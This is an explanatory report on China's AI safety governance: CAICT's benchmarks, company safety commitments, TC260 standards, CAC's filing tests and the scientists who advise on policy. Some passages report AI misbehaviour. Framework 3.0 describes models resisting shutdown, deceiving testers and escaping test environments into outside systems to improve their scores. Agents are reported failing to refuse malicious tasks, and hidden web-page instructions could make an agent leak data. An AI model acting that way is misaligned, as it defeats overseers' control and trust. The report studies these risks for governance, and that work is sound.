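CAICT released the coding results with a 58-page report on AI safety, dated 24 November 2025. The report lists two frontier risks at the model level. One is "alignment resistance", in which a model resists attempts to make it behave as its developers intend. The other is that AI might develop self-awareness, for which CAICT cites a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. The case is weak evidence, since programs can exchange data in an unfamiliar format without being aware of anything.

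CAICT then suggests prioritizing risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the underlying technology is. Severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems have high priority, though CAICT gives no examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries have medium priority, because they are likely and the technology is mature but the harm is fairly limited. Self-awareness and loss of control, which CAICT links to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), have medium to low priority. CAICT considers their potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. The lowest priority could go to risks from applications that are still proofs of concept or that pose little threat even in cyberspace.

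This order is defensible because chatbots already leak data, and a think tank that advises companies would be of little use if it ignored the failures they deal with every week. CAICT also says loss of control calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The method is flawed, however, because it marks down the risk of loss of control twice for almost the same reason. It counts both likelihood and technological maturity, but loss of control seems unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature. The method also has no rule for how much weight to give a very severe harm. The evidence was already changing, too, as Shanghai AI Laboratory had placed some reasoning models in its yellow zone for self-replication four months earlier.

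The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is odd, because Yu Xiaohui had warned at the World AI Conference in July about the misuse of AI in these areas. The omission may reflect how CAICT saw the field. CAICT writes in the report that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

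### Benchmark 2.0 on paper and in practice

On 10 February 2026, less than three months after that report, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which kept the three original dimensions and added three. Concordia AI calls it the most comprehensive overhaul so far. The table lists its scope alongside the results and tests that CAICT published or announced early in 2026.

| Part of the benchmark | What it covers on paper | Early 2026 results and announced tests |
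|---|---|---|
| Content, adversarial and application safety | Harmful output, resistance to attacks, safety in use | Tests announced for coding models and AI smartphones |
| Frontier safety | Self-awareness, deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous domains | Not the subject of the first results |
| Scenario safety | Use in particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport | Not the subject of the first results |
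| Emerging applications | Agents and the platforms that run them | First results, on agents that run on a user's device |

In the first-quarter results, agents rarely produced harmful content, but many still struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This suggests that training a model to avoid forbidden words does not reliably teach it to avoid harmful actions. This matters because an agent on a phone can send messages or change settings, and could do what an attacker wants even if it answers politely.

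The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. They included coding models, smartphones, the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models, the use of agents to automate security work, and how much coding an AI system does autonomously. The last of these could help show whether AI is taking over AI research. But the list as a whole follows the products that companies sell, and few customers are asking for certification that a model will not deceive its developers.

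According to Concordia AI, nobody could yet say when CAICT would test the full range of frontier and scenario risks and publish the results. By adding loss of control to the benchmark, CAICT committed to treating it as a proper subject for testing, and its government connections give that commitment some weight. The addition does not show that any Chinese model has passed such a test.

### How a company enters, and what the public does not learn

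A company that wants CAICT to assess its model registers for a round of tests. For the first round of 2026, CAICT invited registrations in March, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results afterwards. CAICT cannot compel companies to take part, so the alliance helps to recruit them.

A company can show its certificate to customers. CAICT's published results are less useful to a business choosing a supplier because they mostly leave out the models' names. For example, CAICT reported that harmful output from a model it identified only as "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" rose by 200 per cent under attack.

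Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking CAICT's work. Researchers can't repeat a test on a model they can't identify, and they can't see whether the developer fixed the problem in the next version. Companies can also choose to publicize their scores only when they are good.

CAICT rated only four of the 15 coding models below medium risk. Nine of the 15 came from Alibaba, so at least five of Alibaba's models must have been rated medium or high risk. But readers can't tell from these totals whether a particular version is safe to use.

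Naming the models could discourage companies from submitting them, because participation is voluntary and a poor result could become a headline. It could also help criminals choose a model for writing malware. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory named every model it tested without any obvious harm, though it did not need the developers' cooperation. CAICT could at least name a model after its developer has had time to fix the problem, as security researchers usually do with software flaws.

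CAICT also works closely with companies whose models it examines. Staff from Alibaba and CAICT, with a researcher at Nanjing University, wrote *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how accurately models answer factual questions about safety. CAICT and Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, also tested DeepSeek's R1. They found that 6 per cent of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, and described this as a new kind of content security risk. Cooperation makes the tests better informed, because companies have the models and the engineers. But it also meant that one competitor helped decide what counted as a fault in another's product, and anonymous results make any favouritism harder to detect.

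### The December 2024 commitments and the Seoul commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot, another leading developer, was not on the list.

The commitments resemble a set that companies had made seven months earlier at an international AI summit in Seoul. The UK government (2024) announced that 16 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, including only one from mainland China, Zhipu. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, when the organisers quietly added them to the official list.

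The table follows the six clauses of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) and gives the nearest promise from Seoul.

| Clause | What the Chinese signatories promise | Nearest promise from Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organisation | Name a leader responsible for safety, set up specialist teams, define "realistic" risk baselines, manage risk throughout development and use, and take suitable precautions with open-source releases | Set up accountable governance, assess risks throughout a model's life, and define thresholds for severe risks |
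| 2. Testing | Have experts attack models before release or an update, and check reliability in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law | Have experts attack models to find severe threats |
| 3. Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it | Much less detail |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, run regular penetration tests and prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights |
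| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks | Be open with governments and the public about risks and how the company handles them |
| 6. Research | Study risks in new areas such as agents and robots, share the findings, and build AI that helps with pressing social problems | Study the risks of advanced models and use them to help with global problems |
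| No equivalent | | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be sufficiently reduced |

The last row shows the most important difference. The Seoul signatories agreed to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. The Chinese text mentions risk baselines, but it lets each company choose its own and does not say what happens when a model exceeds one. A signatory could find that its model helps people build weapons, record this, release the model anyway and arguably break none of the six clauses.

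The Chinese commitments are stronger in other areas. They cover data and infrastructure security more thoroughly, and they have a specific line on open-source releases, which matters a great deal for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. But the wording is loose, so "appropriate safety measures" for an open model could mean anything from a warning in the documentation to months of testing.

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He also thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since some of the language is identical. He says China often launches a domestic version of an international idea first and later moves closer to the original, because a policy with visibly Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. This is plausible, but by early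 2025 only three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and the largest Chinese technology companies were not among them.

### Who checks whether companies keep their promises

The commitments have no penalties and no outside inspector. CAICT follows up with the signatories, and asked them to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organise their safety teams and which datasets they use for evaluation. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT referred to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic when it encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk.

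By July 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association issued a revised version of the commitments under its own name, CAICT and the alliance had set up a website with brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about what individual companies do. Such summaries cannot show that a particular developer tested a particular model before releasing it, as the second clause requires.

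The website listed the original 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, and five new ones: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round. Most likely, DeepSeek's original signature still stood, but the company took no visible part in the relaunch.

CAICT promised more in a statement it published with CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), saying it would work with signatories to put their promises into practice through disclosure and testing. Testing would be the main advance, because CAICT could compare a company's claims with its model's behaviour. But if CAICT reported the results without naming the companies, the public would still not know which ones had kept their promises.

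Outsiders can partly check whether companies follow the transparency clause. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, found that DeepSeek had clarified where the data for its V3 model came from, but had not separated the pages it collected itself from existing public datasets. This omission does not breach the clause, which does not specifically require companies to disclose training data, but it shows how much a company can leave out and still claim to be transparent.

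AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was also patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Z.ai has since done more, with the risk guide it wrote with Concordia AI and the staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, meanwhile, found that four Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached red lines, in some cases arguing that a pause depended on what competitors did. The gap between Chinese and Western promises is therefore smaller in practice than the two texts suggest.

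### The agent commitments of February 2026

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on the safety of AI agents, again led by the alliance. The 2024 text had mentioned agents only as a subject for research. By 2026 companies were selling them, and CAICT's tests in the first quarter showed how often agents failed to refuse malicious tasks.

The signing came just as OpenClaw, the open-source agent, was becoming popular in China. On 5 February MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In March the national emergency response centre for computer networks warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data.

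The alliance focused on the cloud companies that host the agent for their customers. This was sensible because a few providers can change the settings for a very large number of users, most of whom will never read a security guide. The alliance collected examples of good practice from these companies and ran security tests. CAICT researchers also worked with two universities to disclose and patch a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

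In May, CAC and other departments issued their guidelines on agents. An alliance pledge had come first, as in 2019 and 2020, when one preceded regulation. But the OpenClaw scare would probably have led to official guidance even without a pledge, so the sequence is at best weak evidence that the alliance sets the agenda.

### A second benchmark under the same ministry

In July 2026, five months after CAICT released Benchmark 2.0, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began recruiting companies and experts to build a competing safety benchmark. The centre, like CAICT, works under MIIT. According to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, the centre said that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform to help it comply with the rules.

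The new benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight and cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard for generative AI services also lists 31 risks in five categories. CSET's English version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, lists the centre among the organisations involved. The centre is therefore probably building a tool to help companies show they meet existing requirements, most of which concern content. None of the benchmark's six dimensions specifically covers loss of control or weapons.

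CAICT still has the wider benchmark and the stronger network. It runs the alliance, has two years of results, and one of its experts, Wei Kai, is a vice-chair of the national working group on AI safety standards. But MIIT has not made it the ministry's only tester, and a sister institute has in effect told companies that the existing tests are not good enough. Since companies value these tests largely for the certificates, many may prefer the test that helps them satisfy a regulator. CAICT would then have even less commercial reason to hurry with its tests for deception and loss of control.

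## Who writes the safety standards, and when must companies follow them?

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes most of China's AI safety standards, and almost all of them are officially voluntary. They become hard to avoid when CAC, the internet regulator, uses them to decide whether a company may offer a service to the public. CAC does this with the national safety standard for generative AI, which mostly covers content. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to show that the chatbot rarely produces forbidden text. It does not have to pass a similar test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or could evade human control.

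### From a proposal to a published standard

A company, institute or ministry can propose a national standard. The Standardization Administration decides whether the project goes ahead and which committee handles it. A drafting group writes the text, publishes it for comment and revises it. The committee's members then vote on whether to submit it for approval. The Standardization Administration and the market regulator issue the final version, usually some months before it takes effect.

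The national safety standard for generative AI took effect on 1 November 2025, 21 months after TC260 published a first technical document in February 2024. TC260 had a draft standard by May 2024, and the government issued the final text on 25 April 2025. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the final version is much more detailed than the draft, for example on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data.

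Forty-one organisations drafted the standard, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so several of the companies that have to pass the test helped write it. This is common in standards work, because companies employ most of the engineers who understand the technology. Police and cybersecurity institutes and several universities also took part. CAICT is not on the list, but another institute under the same ministry, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), is listed first.

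The legal force of a document depends on its type:

| Type | Who issues it | Must companies follow it? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council or a body it authorises | Yes | How to label AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The market regulator and the Standardization Administration | Not by itself | Safety requirements for generative AI services |
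| Industry standard | A ministry | Not by itself | A planned MIIT standard on connecting AI models to tools |
| Guidance document | A committee such as TC260 | No | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |

The T in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". A recommended standard can still bind a company if a regulation refers to it, a contract includes it, or officials use it to judge whether the company has met a legal duty. Officials use the generative AI standard this way. According to its introduction, it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation.

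Guidance documents have less force, but TC260 can produce them much faster. After the OpenClaw scare in early 2026, it took only weeks to draft a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing the agent. In September 2025 it had published guidelines for responding to AI security incidents and classifying them by type and severity. Companies have some commercial reason to follow such documents. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a television interview transcript, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng argues that a company that follows the framework voluntarily will earn more trust from its customers.

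### WG9, the working group for AI safety

TC260 announced WG9 on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group for emerging technologies had done most of the committee's AI safety work alongside other subjects, such as quantum computing. Concordia AI lists five leaders:

- Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory (chair)
- Zhang Zhen, of CNCERT, the network emergency centre
- Wei Kai, of CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao, of the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute
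- Hou Yuanwei, of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

Zhou and Wei come from institutions that test AI models. The other three leaders come from bodies that protect networks, support the police or evaluate the security of information technology. That mix suits a committee that deals mainly with cybersecurity, and it means most of the leaders think first about attackers and state security.

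Part of WG9's mandate is to propose a structured system of AI safety standards. TC260 published version 1.0 of such a system in January 2025, listing the standards it planned to write to implement its first governance framework. It released a second framework that September, but had not updated the list to match by the time WG9 began work.

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for it to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Four days later TC260 published six priorities for 2026:

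1. classifying and grading the security of AI applications
2. assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
3. services that imitate human companions
4. agents
5. guardrails, the safeguards around a model
6. data security and personal information

The list does not explicitly include loss of control or weapons. Work on agents and guardrails could cover part of loss of control, which includes agents that resist interruption. But the list mostly follows products that companies already sell, much like CAICT's test schedule.

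Agents have received the most visible attention. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report that TC260 published in spring 2026. The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with measures against each. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene, which would help against more serious failures too.

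The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The first is a general security framework for agents. Others would cover testing, connections between agents, and groups of agents that work together. Given how long the generative AI standard took, WG9 is very unlikely to have completed a national standard of its own by the end of 2026.

### What the chair can decide

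As chair, Zhou can influence which topics WG9 takes up first, whom it consults and how it settles disagreements over wording. This could matter a good deal for frontier risks, because Chinese regulators have no official test for self-replication or deception and Zhou's laboratory has already built tests for both. If WG9 turned one of these tests into a national standard, CAC could ask companies to use it.

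But Zhou cannot issue a standard alone. TC260 must accept the text, and the Standardization Administration must approve it. If the standard is mandatory, a government department must propose it and the State Council, or a body it authorises, must approve it. Even then, CAC decides what its reviewers ask for when a company files a service. The six priorities suggest that these limits matter, since the chair spoke about frontier risks but the committee's plan barely reflected them.

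Zhou also has a conflict of interest, because Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models and would have to meet any standard WG9 writes. A laboratory that helps choose the tests could favour ones its own models pass. Broad membership offers some protection. WG9 has admitted Concordia AI, for example, but Concordia has co-authored work with the laboratory and so is unlikely to oppose its methods.

### How the governance framework changed from 2024 to 2026

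The AI Safety Governance Framework shows most clearly what TC260 and CAC worry about. It lists risks and suggests remedies, some of which later standards turn into detailed requirements. TC260 wrote the first edition to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project in China. The table compares the three editions on four subjects.

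| Subject | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | Adds a principle on preventing loss of control | Describes models that have already resisted shutdown, deceived testers or broken out of test environments |
| Weapons misuse | AI could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Models could spread weapons knowledge and weaken existing controls on it | Attackers could direct complex cyberattacks in plain language and build autonomous cyber weapons |
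| Open models | Flaws in one model can pass to others built on it | More concern about deliberate abuse | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate risk category and a nine-page appendix |

TC260's treatment of loss of control has changed the most. In 2024 it described this as a future scenario. It now writes that models have exploited weaknesses in a test environment, escaped from it and broken into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The committee also warns that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of its development. It wants further work on common guidelines for catastrophic risks.

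TC260 attributes the examples of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers to industry reports and does not name the models. The examples are therefore better evidence of what Chinese officials take seriously than of how often such behaviour occurs. The framework's first priority is promoting AI innovation, so the stronger warnings do not mean that TC260 wants development to stop.

The first two editions differ partly in method. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes the change as a move from a static list of risks to governing a system throughout its life. The second edition also paid more attention to abuse. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the second edition a standards roadmap and highlight its concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

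Framework 3.0 is fairly even-handed on open models. It criticises their weaknesses, but it also criticises closed models because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders have trouble checking them. The new edition also prohibits certain acts in downloading and using open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a longer transcript of the interview with Wen. These prohibitions may guide an ordinary company that adapts an open model, but they will do little to stop a criminal, especially since the document has no penalties of its own.

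Wen says agents are getting new attention because models moved, from late 2025, from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what they did online could have effects in the physical world. The framework therefore covers agents that misuse someone's identity or permissions, misunderstand a goal, call a compromised tool, or act on a corrupted memory. It also has a category for robots and other AI with a physical body.

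Weapons risks have also drawn attention outside the framework. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that CAC had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The regulator now recognises these dangers, as do the scientists around it, but it has not set a test for them.

CAC is also close to the framework's drafting. The official Xinhua notice names only two contributors, both from CAC's system, and describes the others as specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. Any of WG9, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT may have contributed, but the notice does not mention them and provides no evidence that Zhou's group led the writing.

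### A chatbot goes through the filing system

Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The company first applies to CAC's provincial office, which reviews the application and sends it to CAC in Beijing. Products built on a model that has already been filed can use a simpler registration process.

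The company uses the national standard to prepare its assessment. The standard's 31 risks fall into these categories:

| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
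| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure |

The company must first reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a term that covers the risks in the first four categories. After filtering the data, staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software checks a further sample of at least 10 per cent of the data, with a pass mark of 98 per cent.

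Next, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Each of the 17 risks in the first two categories needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company chooses how to distribute the remaining 870. It must update the bank at least once a month. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to help detect forbidden content.

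The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the chatbot's answers. It repeats the process with software as the judge. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of answers must pass each time.

A separate test checks whether the chatbot refuses the right questions. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer, then tests it on at least 300 of each. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the company can't pass by making the chatbot avoid politics.

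The pass rates are averages, so a chatbot could fail every question about one risk and still score highly. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 about one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that answered those 25 badly and the rest well would score 97.5 per cent. A reviewer would probably notice if the failures were about subverting the state, but would more easily miss failures on privacy, which may have only 20 questions in the bank.

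If the chatbot fails any required item, the company has not met that part of the standard. It can retrain the model, change the filters and test again. If everything passes, the company submits its assessment and supporting documents. Its results are a starting point for the review because it wrote the questions and ran the tests itself. Under the standard, regulators and outside testers can use the same methods to check the results.

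CAC makes the final decision. If it accepts the filing, the company may open the chatbot to the public, and CAC adds the service to a published list. If it doesn't, the company must fix the problems and file again, or keep the service off the public market. The recommended standard is therefore close to compulsory, because a company that ignored it would have to convince the same reviewers some other way.

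It is less certain how strictly companies follow the rest of the standard. CSET doubts that the more demanding measures can be enforced in an industry with fierce competition and rapid releases. For instance, the standard calls for a new internal assessment after every important update, which gives a developer that updates its model every few weeks an incentive to decide that an update was unimportant.

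### Whether frontier risks have a similar gate

The filing system tests a chatbot's outputs, and none of its 31 risks is a dangerous capability. A question about making a bomb might count under terrorism or physical harm, and a good chatbot would refuse to answer it. But the test does not measure how much weapons knowledge the model contains, whether it can break into a network, or whether it would deceive its developers. The security provisions, which include regular checks for hidden backdoors in the model, are useful but do not cover these either.

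The filing requirement also applies only to services for the public, so a company that trains a dangerous model for internal use does not need to file it. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI through a chat interface, a programming interface or something similar. This definition does not clearly cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights.

The nearest thing to a check before training is a set of rules that MIIT and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026. The rules require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. A committee could in principle stop a dangerous model before training begins, which CAC's filing system cannot do.

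The ethics review is not really a frontier safety test. A company may use its own committee or pay an outside service centre, and the rules have no equivalent of the red and yellow lines in Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework. AI Safety in China notes that CAICT and CESI plan supporting standards on risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills. The review's effect depends on these standards, which are not yet written, and it could become much more useful if they included tests for weapons capabilities or loss of control.

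A comprehensive AI law could create a dedicated check that companies must pass, but the existing drafts come from scholars. The government has instead been adding AI provisions to existing laws. AI Safety in China found that a 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for AI developers, and Geopolitechs describes CAC as in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI.

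CAC can still write binding rules quickly for a specific product. In April 2026, it and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, less than four months after publishing a draft. Since 15 July, companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. The final rules dropped the draft's requirement that a human take over a conversation in a crisis, which companies would have found difficult to meet at scale. Companies would probably raise the same kind of objection to a binding test for frontier models.

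### What regulators can do after release

Under the 2023 rules, CAC and other departments can inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They can warn a company that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. These powers would probably be enough to take a dangerous chatbot offline, whatever made it dangerous.

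They are much weaker against an open model, because officials can order a Chinese platform to remove the files but can't recall copies already downloaded. China introduced new AI export controls in the autumn of 2026, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open weights.

Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told the state broadcaster CCTV that the new framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same CCTV report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology support centre, said China still needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. If CAC's own technical staff see gaps in these relatively established areas, they probably cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities.

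Courts add some pressure after harm has occurred. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, under which a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the court's official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. Recommended standards could become important because judges need some way to decide what a careful developer would have done.

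### MIIT's parallel standards

MIIT sets its own industry standards for the sectors it oversees. It set up a committee for AI industry standards in December 2024. In March 2026 it invited comments on 121 planned industry standards, according to the financial newspaper National Business Daily. One concerns the secure use of the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

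MIIT's standard would cover the link between an agent and its tools, which overlaps directly with TC260's work on agents. TC260's general framework would cover an agent as a whole, and another of its proposed standards concerns connections between agents. A company that sells a shopping agent might therefore have to consult documents from both, and a stolen password or malicious tool would fall under each.

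The two programmes share many experts, which should reduce the risk of outright contradictions. Wei Kai, who helps lead WG9, works for an institute under MIIT, and CESI, also under MIIT, was listed first among the drafters of TC260's generative AI standard. There is also a reasonable case for the division, since MIIT knows how the industry builds its products, while CAC and TC260 know more about content and network security.

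The overlap could still slow work on frontier risks, because neither programme is clearly responsible for them. CAC's system controls whether a model can be released, but tests mainly for content. MIIT's system includes CAICT's benchmark, which covers deception and loss of control, and the new ethics reviews, but has no pre-release test of a model's dangerous capabilities. If the two sides develop separate tests, companies may be able to choose the easier one until a regulator requires one of them for release.

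## How do prominent scientists influence Chinese AI policy?

A small group of senior scientists and policy scholars advise Chinese officials on AI, and several of them have warned for years that it could cause a catastrophe. The party's top leaders have adopted some of their language. For example, a science ministry committee wrote in 2021 that AI must always stay under human control, and Xi Jinping adopted the principle in 2023. Their more demanding proposals, such as compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, have not become rules.

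### Routes from an expert to a decision

Technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy. According to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), Chinese executives are less eager and less able to do so, and academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. A well-connected professor in Beijing therefore probably has more influence on policy than an equally prominent one in California, as long as the professor's advice fits the party's aims.

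Scientists influence policy most directly by briefing the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, who hold study sessions on subjects they consider important. An outside expert lectures, and then Xi speaks. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, led the session on AI in 2018, and the engineer Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo at the next one in April 2025.

Most advice reaches officials more slowly. Ministries appoint experts to committees that draft principles, and some scientists run laboratories or standards groups whose work officials can adopt. Scholars also write confidential reports for officials, which could be very influential, but outsiders rarely know what the reports recommend or who reads them.

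Published articles give some idea of what policy advisers think. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes a March 2025 article by researchers at a think tank under the science ministry. They warned that AI could help people design toxins or plan biological attacks, and proposed registering the institutions and staff that work on dual-use technologies. One of the researchers, Xu Ye, had helped draft several of China's Five-Year Plans. In February 2025, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar, argued in a party-run journal that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda.

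### Seven influential advisers

Andrew Yao spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He returned to China in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua, where he created an elite undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. Singer and colleagues note that Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. In July 2024, Yao warned that AI could eliminate humanity and called it "a new species" far more powerful than people. His clearest contribution is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. He launched it in October 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

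Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In a December 2025 lecture that Concordia AI summarised, he said the threat of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had risen from "low" to "medium". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that he called for research to define red lines and for "safety by design". The July 2025 IDAIS statement, which he signed, included both ideas. Other signatories had similar views, so it is hard to say how much of the text was his.

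Xue Lan is a scholar of technology policy who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the science ministry committee that wrote the 2021 principle on human control, which is the most traceable contribution by any of the seven. On 30 April 2026 he spoke in Washington at a public meeting on existential risks from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

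Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the same committee and directs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute. In 2023 he warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He also co-led a World Internet Conference report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, in which he, Wang and colleagues call for a global system centred on the UN. Contributors came from CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax. The Chinese government already preferred to work through the UN, so the report may reflect official policy more than it shaped it.

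Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs WG9. When he first spoke publicly as the laboratory's director, in July 2024, he called for a shift in AI research towards safety. A year later he proposed a scale from L1 to L5 that would match safety requirements to a system's abilities, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). In 2025 Huo Fupeng of the NDRC publicly credited Zhou's "45-degree law", a rare case of an official doing so for a Chinese scientist's safety idea.

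Zheng Nanning is an unusual member of this group. He specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, and was president of Xi'an Jiaotong University for eleven years and a delegate to three party congresses. He had not spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before he briefed the Politburo. Three months later he told the World AI Conference that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training, its development could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

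Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, heads a Tsinghua centre that holds long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led the development of AI principles that included safety and controllability. In February 2025 she wrote in the South China Morning Post that the leading AI powers should cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry.

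### Where they disagree

The clearest disagreement is over open models. In the same article, Fu challenged Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that they are safer than closed Western ones because their transparency makes problems easier to find.

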